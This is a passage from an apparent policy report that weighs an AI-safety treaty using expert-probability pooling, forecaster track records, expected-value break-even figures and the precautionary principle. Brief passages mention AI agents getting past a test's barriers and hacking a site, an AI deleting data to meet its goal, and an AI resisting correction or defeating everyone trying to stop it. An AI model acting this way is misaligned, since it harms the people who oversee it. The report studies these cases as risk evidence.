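Asking experts for full distributions also matters. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights. Cooke (2026) argues in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts should not combine experts' single best guesses at all, because a few wild errors swamp the average and adding more experts makes the problem worse.

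Cooke's warning is about estimates of quantities such as counts and costs, which can be wrong by any amount. A probability of catastrophe is already a full distribution over whether it happens, so averaging probabilities is closer to what he recommends than to what he warns against.

The harder problem is finding calibration questions. A volcanologist's answers about other eruptions are good evidence of how well that person understands volcanoes, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to ask forecasters about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) acknowledges that forecasters can't be scored directly even on the arrival of AI that matches people across most mental work. It recommends tracking their accuracy on nearer-term questions, such as benchmark results, and giving more weight to the forecasters who do well.

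### How well people have forecast AI

Recent checks of forecasts mostly favour people who expected fast AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

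The researchers' worst miss was larger. In December 2024, over 1,000 of them forecast when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 points. This mixed record is a reason to weight individual forecasters by their own results instead of assuming that everyone with the same job title makes the same mistake.

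The best comparison for a treaty comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because its participants gave both short-term forecasts and estimates of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall but differed on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

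A crude way to weight the two groups is to multiply each group's three probabilities together. The experts' product is 17 times the superforecasters', so a government that began by trusting the groups equally would now give the experts about 95% of the weight. The groups' extinction estimates are 3% and 0.38%, which average 1.7% with equal weights and 2.9% with the new ones. Even this shift is too large, because all three benchmarks tested the same generation of language models and so are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

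Track records on AI progress need careful interpretation, because a person could predict benchmark scores perfectly and have no idea whether capable systems will resist correction, or whether people could stop them if they did. Someone who guesses high on every question about AI would have looked skilled in 2025 and 2026, and would also give a high probability of catastrophe. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This is some evidence for the sceptics' view that societies change slowly, even though many sceptics were wrong about the technology.

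The record on progress is still somewhat relevant to the risk, because the 2026 expert panel's estimate was five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. Sceptics whose low estimates depended on slow progress should therefore raise them. FrontierMath provides little new information for sceptics who already expected rapid progress but doubted the later steps.

The outcome of a single event can't settle whether 0.1% or 5% was the better estimate, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be in a position to adjust the weights given to the two estimates. Even with many comparable, independent dangers, about 60 would have to pass harmlessly before the 5% forecaster looked clearly wrong by the usual statistical standard.

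### When an expert meets an equally good dissenter

We can't use scores to choose between the camps, but perhaps the experts should move their estimates closer together. Philosophers have debated this as the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. It seems unreasonable for either to stay confident before checking again.

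Conciliationists hold that disagreement with a peer is evidence that you have made a mistake, so you should move towards the other person's view. The strictest version gives both views equal weight. Applying this advice still requires a rule for combining the estimates. An expert at 0.1% who gives equal weight to a peer at 50% would move to about 25% by averaging the probabilities, but to about 3% by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

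Defenders of standing firm reply that the original evidence still counts. Thomas Kelly argues that if one person has weighed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, treating them alike ignores the difference between good and bad reasoning. But both people will think they are the one who weighed it correctly.

Adam Elga, who favours giving peers equal weight, pointed out that messy disputes rarely resemble the restaurant bill example. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so neither regards the other as equally reliable on the subject. The AI camps also disagree about related questions, such as how quickly societies change. This may partly excuse the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration for barely changing their estimates. A conciliationist could answer that judging someone less reliable because they disagree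 with you about the related questions is just an indirect way of trusting yourself.

A government that is expert in neither view has no assessment of its own to defend. An expert's continued confidence is very little help to it, since on some respectable accounts of disagreement both sides can reasonably remain confident. Giving the two views equal weight is a reasonable default until the government finds grounds to trust one side more. It can ask whether the experts reached their views independently, how accurate they have been on related questions, what they stand to gain, and whether they can state the opposing argument in a form its supporters accept.

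The government should also collect the experts' estimates both before and after they discuss them. If it collected them only afterwards, and the ten members of a split panel had all moved to 5% out of respect for one another, it would see what looked like ten separate judgments of 5%. It would not know that some had begun near zero and others above one half, or that there was a disagreement worth investigating.

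### Keith's case against pooling

Giving each of ten experts a tenth of the weight assumes that the share of experts who hold a view equals the probability that the view is correct. Keith (1996) rejected that assumption in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*. He was writing about climate change, where experts sometimes disagree because they have different models of how the system works. When judgments are widely split for this reason, Keith thought analysts should work out what each judgment would imply for the decision and keep the results separate.

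The invented panel illustrates his worry. If the organisers had invited five more experts whose estimate was 0.1%, the mean would have been 12.3% instead of 18.4%, although nothing about AI would have changed. The gap between the 5% median among AI researchers and the 25% median among summit attendees suggests that real surveys have the same problem.

Suppose again that a strict treaty is worth signing only if the probability is above 4%. Taken separately, six of the ten experts' estimates support signing and four don't, so the government knows that its decision depends on which experts it believes. For a less demanding duty to report AI incidents, worthwhile above 0.05%, all ten estimates support signing, so the government doesn't need to pool them. Decision rules that use a range of probabilities instead of one number build on the same idea.

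The government must still decide whether to sign. If it declines the strict treaty on cost-benefit grounds, it is acting as though the probability were below 4%, and it has implicitly weighted the experts' estimates. This doesn't show that equal weights are the right ones, but Keith's procedure at least makes the choice visible, so that ministers can be asked to defend it.

A related doubt is whether the subject has experts at all. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* separates topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. AI catastrophe is hard to place in either group, because machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and security officials know something about how states respond to threats, but very few people know both. A government therefore has good reason to question each group about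 its own part of the problem, and less reason to treat everyone's final percentage as equally expert.

### Why beliefs and values can't both be averaged

A decision about a treaty depends on values as well as probabilities, and people also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much the treaty would burden them. Averaging their probabilities and their values separately, then choosing the option with the highest expected value, can produce a decision that everyone involved opposes.

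The two ministers in a hypothetical cabinet are voting on a treaty that would eliminate the risk of losing control of AI. The first puts that risk at 10% but thinks life afterwards would be tolerable, so losing control would be only 8 times as bad as the burden of the treaty. The expected benefit of signing is 0.1 × 8, or 0.8 times the burden, so the minister votes against. The second thinks losing control would be 800 times as bad as the burden but puts its probability at 0.1%. The expected benefit is again 0.8 times the burden, so this minister also votes against.

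The average probability is 5.05% and the average loss is 404 times the cost. Their product gives a benefit of about 20 times the cost, so the cabinet should sign a treaty that both its members reject. Pooling the odds instead gives a probability of 1.04% and a benefit of about 4 times the cost, so the cabinet should still sign.

A more sophisticated formula cannot rule out such conflicts. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered every procedure that derives a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative. They proved that the only procedures meeting both requirements are those in which one person's beliefs become the group's, whatever the other members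 believe.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result from a different starting point. He required only that the group's preferences fit some set of probabilities and values, like a rational individual's, and that the group respect unanimous preferences. Under weak versions of the second requirement, and some technical conditions, the group's preferences must be those of a single member. Under a strong version, no group preferences can meet both requirements. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, also by Mongin, notes an exception for groups whose members share the same probabilities or the same values, but this exception does not help with AI.

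The most persuasive solution is to weaken the requirement that society follow unanimous preferences. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each regards death as five times as bad as victory is good, so each must be at least 83% sure of winning, and they can't both be right. Their agreement rests on contradictory beliefs, so society has no reason to defer to it. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", and *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) examines its implications for the rule that unanimous preferences should prevail.

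Gilboa and his colleagues keep that rule only for choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that the group's probabilities and values must then both be weighted sums of its members', so averaging is permissible again. The two ministers' votes resemble the duel, since each rejects the treaty because of a belief the other thinks is wrong by a factor of 100. A prime minister who noticed this would have good reason to ask the ministers about the risk and the stakes separately instead of treating the vote as final. The prime minister would still have to explain signing a treaty that the whole cabinet opposed.

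Even then, averaging beliefs causes a problem once new evidence arrives. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under some mild conditions, a group can keep maximising expected value and also update correctly only if it averages its members' values and pools their beliefs geometrically. This is the odds-based pool again, in which a single expert who answers zero forces the group's probability to zero. A government that wants to be consistent as it learns would have to accept that result or find a defensible reason to disallow answers of zero.

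## The expected-value argument for a treaty

A government that has settled on a probability of catastrophe, or a range of them, can compare what a treaty would save with what it would cost. It needs four numbers:

- p, the probability of AI catastrophe without the treaty;
- r, the share of that probability the treaty removes;
- L, the loss if catastrophe happens;
- C, the cost of the treaty.

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p without the treaty and would cause a loss L, and that the treaty would reduce that probability by a fraction r at a cost C. The treaty's expected benefit is then p × r × L. The argument for signing assumes that a government should choose the option with the higher expected value, and that p × r × L is greater than C. If r is positive, the second premise is true when p is greater than C / (rL), so a government that puts p above this break-even probability should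 sign.

### Putting a price on the loss

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure measures what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so people could reasonably pay it over a decade or two. The estimate includes only people already alive.

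Jones compares this with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back economic activity. At $10 million a life, removing the whole risk would have been worth about $30,000 per person, or 35% of a year's GDP. The United States thus accepted a large, sudden cost to reduce a risk smaller than many estimates for AI, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York objects that Covid deaths were plain to see and the costs of the response were well defined. He argues that the AI risk is more speculative and that it is less clear what the money would buy.

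Jones also models how much to spend on reducing AI risk. In the baseline case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9% to 29.5%. Across 10 million runs with randomly drawn assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although the best amount is zero in a third of them. The best amount is also zero if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

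These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the benefit but only one year's sacrifice in the cost. The simpler calculation doesn't have this problem, so the $100,000 figure is a better basis for the treaty argument than the 15.8%.

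### From p to r

Suppose a treaty costs 2% of income for ten years in a country where income averages $88,000 a person. C is then $17,600 a person. With L at $10 million, the treaty breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.18 percentage points. The break-even probability of catastrophe is about 0.9% if the treaty removes a fifth of the risk, and about 9% if it removes a fiftieth.

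Of the three advisers at the start of the report, those at 5% and 50% would both favour signing if r is 20%, but only the one at 50% would if r is 2%. The choice of pooling rule can also change the decision. For the invented panel, both the median of 5% and the mean of 18.4% support signing if r is 20%, but only the mean does if r is 2%.

Someone who puts p at 5% can therefore accept the danger and still reject this treaty, because they doubt it would reduce the risk much. A tenfold disagreement about r matters as much as one about p, but the surveys described earlier collected estimates only of p. A government would learn more by also asking its advisers how much a specific treaty text would lower their estimate of p.

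Multiplying an average p by an average r can also mislead, because the two may be linked. If AI systems are very hard to make safe, catastrophe is more likely and extra time also helps less. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that p is 20% and r is 2%, or that p is 1% and r is 40%. The treaty cuts the risk by 0.4 percentage points in either case, but multiplying the averages, 10.5% and 21%, gives a cut of 2.2 points. With the smaller cut, the treaty in the example still passes the expected-value test, but by a much smaller margin.

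### Whether a treaty could raise the risk

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind it. The inputs are illustrative and describe an extremely dangerous world, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The resulting values are therefore not estimates, but it is useful to see what changes them.

In the model, a 12-month pause by both countries, during which safety research continues, lowers the probability to 27%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, because the rival needs a year to catch up. A treaty gets credit only for what wouldn't have happened anyway, so if the leader would have paused for a year regardless, a one-year treaty adds very little. A longer pause needs the rival's agreement. (How the rival would behave is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

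With a 24-month joint pause, the probability falls to 7% if the first country to finish its AI ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by using that AI to stop other dangerous systems. If the second country instead completes its own system with weaker safety knowledge, the probability is 79%. The value of r therefore depends heavily on what happens after the pause.

A treaty could also have negative expected value if it binds only careful countries. In Gan's model, when only the leader restrains itself, some rules make its own AI safer but the world as a whole more dangerous. Examples are a cap on monthly risk and a requirement that AI research use models that are several months old. Both slow the leader most near the end of development, when systems are most capable and the rival can catch up.

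Even a pause that everyone keeps could add risk. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan separates the danger of using existing AI, which grows with time, from the danger of each further step in capability. A pause stops the steps, but people keep using existing AI. The monthly benefit of pausing is m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total danger still ahead and w is the danger of standing still for a month. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger. In Gan's scenario, where development at full speed takes 18 months, a pause stops being worthwhile after month 15.9, because by then little danger lies ahead and the existing systems are already risky.

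The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. The enforcement system might become a tool of dictatorship. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later one that would have been more useful. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once the limits are lifted.

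Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much that last problem matters. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start of development, with the spare computing power moved into safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if developers then keep to their original pace. If a similar pause begins six weeks later and developers return to putting half of their much larger computing power into research, the probability is 20%, so most of the benefit remains. But the model assumes that the danger of a step in capability depends on its size and not on how fast developers take it, which leaves out much of what people fear about a sudden surge. The MIRI draft tries to prevent the surge by restricting algorithm research as well as training, which has greater downsides.

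A government unsure whether r is positive can use the average value of r. If it sees a 60% chance that the treaty cuts the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth, r averages 8% and the break-even probability rises from 0.9% to 2.2%. If r is negative on average, no value of p justifies signing, and a higher p makes the treaty worse. An adviser who expects the treaty to increase the risk by pushing AI into secret laboratories should therefore oppose it more strongly if they put the probability of catastrophe at 50% than if they put it at 0.1%.

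### The lives that delay would cost

The $17,600 in the example covers lost income but not lost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and advanced AI might find treatments that would save many of them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where refusing the operation is also dangerous.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97%. This threshold depends on the size of the assumed gain, and would fall to 33% if AI medicine added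 only 20 years. He also assumes that people value the thousandth extra year as much as the first, though he notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death.

A treaty that delays superintelligence calls for a different comparison. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting exposes people to ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year while safety research steadily lowers the risk of launching. If safety research cuts that risk by 20% a year, his formula gives these waits:

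| Risk of catastrophe if launched today | Best wait if AI extends life to 1,400 years | Best wait if AI adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 50% | 7.3 years | 12.1 years |

If the starting risk is 5%, waiting a year lowers it by only one percentage point, while 2.5% of people die before the cure arrives. The case for waiting is even weaker if safety research is slow. If research cuts the risk by only 2% a year, it is best not to wait at all in the 1,400-year case, even with a starting risk of 50%.

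Bostrom argues that safety research would go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Of the commitments described earlier, a conditional commitment fits this plan much better than a prohibition lasting decades. He considers only the interests of people alive today and says that no policy follows from the analysis by itself. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring acceleration and calls that position abhorrent.

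In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%, under a fairly standard assumption about how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1%, because someone who already has plenty gains little from more. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer life and extinction risk are both matters of survival, so extra years don't lose value the way extra money does.

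*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise finds that only a very small extinction risk is acceptable under this kind of assumption, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Jones's thresholds come from comparing using AI with never using it, so they apply most directly to a permanent ban. Houlden (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* to include the option of pausing for safety work. Houlden also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, and finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting high risk.

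If AI medicine would halve the death rate, as Jones assumes, each year of delay adds half a percentage point to a person's risk of dying. If a life is valued at $10 million, the cost of delay in the break-even formula is $50,000 per person for each year.

| Cost of the treaty per person | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) | Break-even p if r is 20% | Break-even p if r is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
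| 0.01% of income for ten years ($88) | 0.0009 | 0.004% | 0.04% |
| 2% of income for ten years ($17,600) | 0.18 | 0.9% | 9% |
| The same, plus a one-year delay to the medicine ($67,600) | 0.68 | 3.4% | 34% |
| The same, plus a ten-year delay to the medicine ($517,600) | 5.2 | 26% | None high enough |

The last two rows probably overstate the cost. The $10 million figure is for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left to live, and most people whom new medicine would save are older. Bostrom himself expects clinical trials to delay medical gains from AI systems that fall just short of human level. A treaty could also let medical AI continue while it limits general-purpose systems. But the lives lost because of a ten-year halt could still be worth far more than the lost income, and advocates of strict limits have to count them. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo beneficial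 AI and defend it by arguing that racing is even more dangerous. For a halt this long, that defence works only if p is high and the treaty removes much of the risk.

### How much the future is worth

Some estimates of L are far lower than Jones's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) prices human extinction at about $543.5 trillion, the midpoint between the world's total wealth ($487 trillion) and a figure based on $50,000 a life ($600 trillion). At that valuation, a treaty costing 2 per cent of world output for ten years, or roughly $23 trillion, would have to cut the risk by about 4 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.18. This valuation is hard to defend, because total wealth measures what people own, not what they would give up to stay alive, and $50,000 is one two-hundredth of the value US agencies use for a life.

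The $10 million figure also applies only to deaths, while AI catastrophe as defined here includes a permanent loss of control that people survive. If half of all such catastrophes killed nobody and the analyst counted those as no loss, the break-even probabilities would double. Few people would count permanent disempowerment as no loss, but no market or safety rule provides a dollar value for it.

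Counting future generations raises L. In his spending model, Jones adds a single future generation the size of today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, which triples L. The treaty in the example would then break even at a p of 0.3% instead of 0.9%. Counting the trillions of people who might one day live would lower the break-even p almost to zero.

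In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to this last step because it would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on it. They also think it is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

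Giving more weight to the future can justify taking more risk. Jones's growth paper finds that if AI halves death rates and society gives much more weight to the future, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. That result again compares using AI with never using it. A ten-year delay would deprive people alive today of ten years of better medicine, but their distant descendants would lose almost nothing. Someone who gives great weight to future generations therefore has strong reasons to support a temporary treaty that lowers the risk and to fear one that becomes permanent.

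### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Critics sometimes object that the expected-value argument relies on multiplying a speculative probability by an enormous loss. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Bostrom developed. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But if he maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet, however low Pascal sets the probability.

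In 2009, Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate economics, which he called the dismal theorem. In many economic models, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of extreme losses also falls slowly as the losses get larger (a "fat tail"), the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite, and the models imply that society should give up almost everything to protect against the worst cases. Weitzman took this mainly as a warning that cost-benefit analysis can depend on how the analyst treats the extremes.

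William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs both conditions. If the tails are thinner, or if there is a limit to how bad zero consumption can be, the result is no longer infinite. People accept small risks of death for money or convenience every day, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad. He also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, society should pay any amount to remove a tiny chance of being destroyed by an asteroid.

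Neither problem affects the treaty in the example. Its L is finite, and at a cost of $17,600 the treaty passes only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 570. That is roughly an American's chance of dying within a year in their late thirties, which is large enough to justify buying life insurance. The charge does apply to someone who concedes that the treaty would cut the risk by only one in a billion, then justifies the treaty by adding trillions of future people to L.

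Some philosophers would reject such arguments because they think very small probabilities should be ignored. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because that was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. In 2019 Bradley Monton proposed a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. Anyone using a threshold must also decide what counts as one risk. A 1-in-1,000 chance of dying this year is well above Buffon's limit, but the 365 daily risks that make up that chance are all below the limit.

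The sensible quantity to test is the treaty's whole effect, p × r. Even under Buffon's strict threshold, a government may count the benefit once p reaches 0.05% if r is 20%, or 0.5% if r is 2%. Above those values of p, the Pascal's mugging objection fails, and the government should judge the treaty on its costs. The 5% median among AI researchers is far above both values. The 0.12% median among the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration passes only if r is 20%, and LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% fails in either case. But someone that sceptical can reject costly limits without the Pascal's mugging objection, because the costs of the treaty in the example exceed its expected benefits when p is below 0.9%.

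The threshold matters more for cheap readiness obligations. A duty that costs $88 a person over ten years breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 114,000. Buffon would ignore a chance that small, but governments often don't. The US Environmental Protection Agency regulates pollutants that pose lifetime cancer risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A defender of Buffon could answer that a pollution rule covering 300 million people is almost certain to save some of them, while the AI duty will most likely save nobody. But both give each person protected the same kind of benefit, a slightly smaller chance of dying.

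A greater difficulty with effects this small is knowing whether they raise or lower the risk. An incident-reporting duty that removes 1% of the risk would be worth $100 a person to someone who puts p at 0.1%, slightly more than the $88 it costs. But if the reports also helped rivals copy dangerous methods, the duty might raise the risk by 1% instead, and a larger L would then increase the expected loss.

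## The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle seems to let a government that can't settle on p or r avoid the calculation, because under it, governments should guard against some dangers before scientists agree on how likely they are. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

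This is a weak version of the principle. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but a minister can still reject a measure because it costs too much or wouldn't work. A strong version requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists adopted one at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the proof need not amount to certainty, so how strict the requirement is depends largely on the standard of proof that regulators set.

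Applied to AI, the weak version would stop a government from rejecting a treaty merely because experts disagree. The strong version would bar a company from training a more capable model until it had shown that people could control that model. Since nobody can yet tell from a model's parameters how it will behave in new circumstances, a demanding standard of proof would effectively halt the training of more capable models.

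### One form, several settings

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that the many versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure. A damage condition specifies how bad the harm must be, a knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be, and a remedy specifies what to do about a threat that meets both conditions. Changing any part produces a different principle.

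| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proposer must show safety |
| UN World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Potential adverse effects | Effects not fully understood | Don't proceed |
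| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | The destruction of humanity | Nobody can safely test for the capability | Halt until researchers show it is safe |

"Weak" and "strong" are therefore rough labels. The MIRI draft has the most demanding damage condition in the table but also one of the harshest remedies. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing from the varied precautions used in navigation that ranking such practices by strength makes little sense.

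The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a finer classification from Richard Stewart. Stewart's mildest version resembles the Rio Declaration. Another keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The MIRI cap of 10^24 operations is an example, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many without leading to catastrophe. A third version would require developers to use the best available safety technology, and the harshest would ban the activity. Under either of these two, the activity's supporters could escape the requirement by showing that it poses no appreciable risk.

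Sunstein accepts the weak version, which he calls a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty. He thinks the remaining task is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. This resembles the ladder of AI obligations, which has reporting and testing at the bottom and limits higher up.

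Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, adds that a government should require less evidence before adopting a remedy that will produce more evidence. Incident reports and shared tests would produce it. A prohibition would reveal little about how larger models behave, though it could give safety researchers time to study existing models.

### How much evidence makes a harm worth taking seriously

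Without some minimum standard of evidence, any frightening story would trigger the principle. The philosopher Hopster notes, in work on climate uncertainty, that scholars agree the harm must be a realistic possibility. It doesn't have to be probable. The philosopher David Resnik calls a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance because it fits what people already know or resembles something that has happened before. On his account, a threat can be plausible and still almost certain not to happen. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% therefore doesn't show that AI catastrophe is implausible. To show that, he would need to argue that one of the steps leading to catastrophe can't happen.

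The evidence is good for the early links, since AI agents got past the barriers around a test and hacked Hugging Face in 2026. The last link, an AI that permanently defeats everyone trying to stop it, rests on analogy. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, breaks the danger into three steps and finds precedents for each:

- Machines already surpass people in narrow fields such as chess.
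- AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and found that deleting it was quickest.
- Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

Tokson, a law professor, says that anyone can estimate the three probabilities and multiply them. The precedents make the danger plausible, but the last one, humans wiping out other species, barely helps in estimating how likely the danger is. Those species had not built humans, and could not study them in a laboratory or cut off their electricity.

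Tokson also cites a survey in which most AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. If he means Grace's 2023 survey, that figure fits only the version of the question that named loss of control as the cause. Even so, half of more than a thousand AI researchers gave the danger at least a 5% chance, which makes it hard to dismiss as fantasy. AI catastrophe therefore meets the low minimum standard of evidence.

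Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that, given the stakes, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Critics of this kind of reasoning object that discounting reassuring evidence, but not alarming evidence, will gradually distort what people believe.

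One reply is that regulators and scientists have different jobs. A scientist wants to know the truth, while a regulator may prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, much as people tolerate antivirus software that sometimes blocks a harmless program. This reply is convincing if false alarms do little harm. An unnecessary reporting duty for AI would do little harm, but an unnecessary halt lasting decades would do much more.

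### Sunstein's objection to the strong version

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. On his account, it forbids regulation, inaction "and every step in between".

A treaty that halts AI for ten years illustrates the problem. At the current rate, some 620 million people would die in that time. If AI medicine would have saved even one in fifty of them, about 12 million people would die because of the halt, which is serious and irreversible damage. Supporters of the halt can't prove that it would do no such harm, any more than developers can prove that their next model is safe. The strong version of the principle therefore forbids both building the AI and adopting the treaty that would stop it.

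Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on one of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so they may give more weight to deaths from AI than to deaths that AI could have prevented. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. This bias could increase or reduce fear of AI, because a researcher's viral resignation is vivid, but nobody has ever seen an AI catastrophe.

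Governments are just as selective. Europe has taken more precautions than the United States against hormones in beef, but fewer against mad cow disease. Defenders of precaution have responded by narrowing the cases in which a government should prepare for the worst.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that a government should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin, only if four conditions hold:

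- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The government cares little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options it rejects could end unacceptably.
- The outcomes are realistic.

People disagree about whether anyone can assign reliable probabilities to AI catastrophe. The very wide spread of expert estimates suggests that nobody can, but a superforecaster with an excellent record may consider 0.38% a usable figure.

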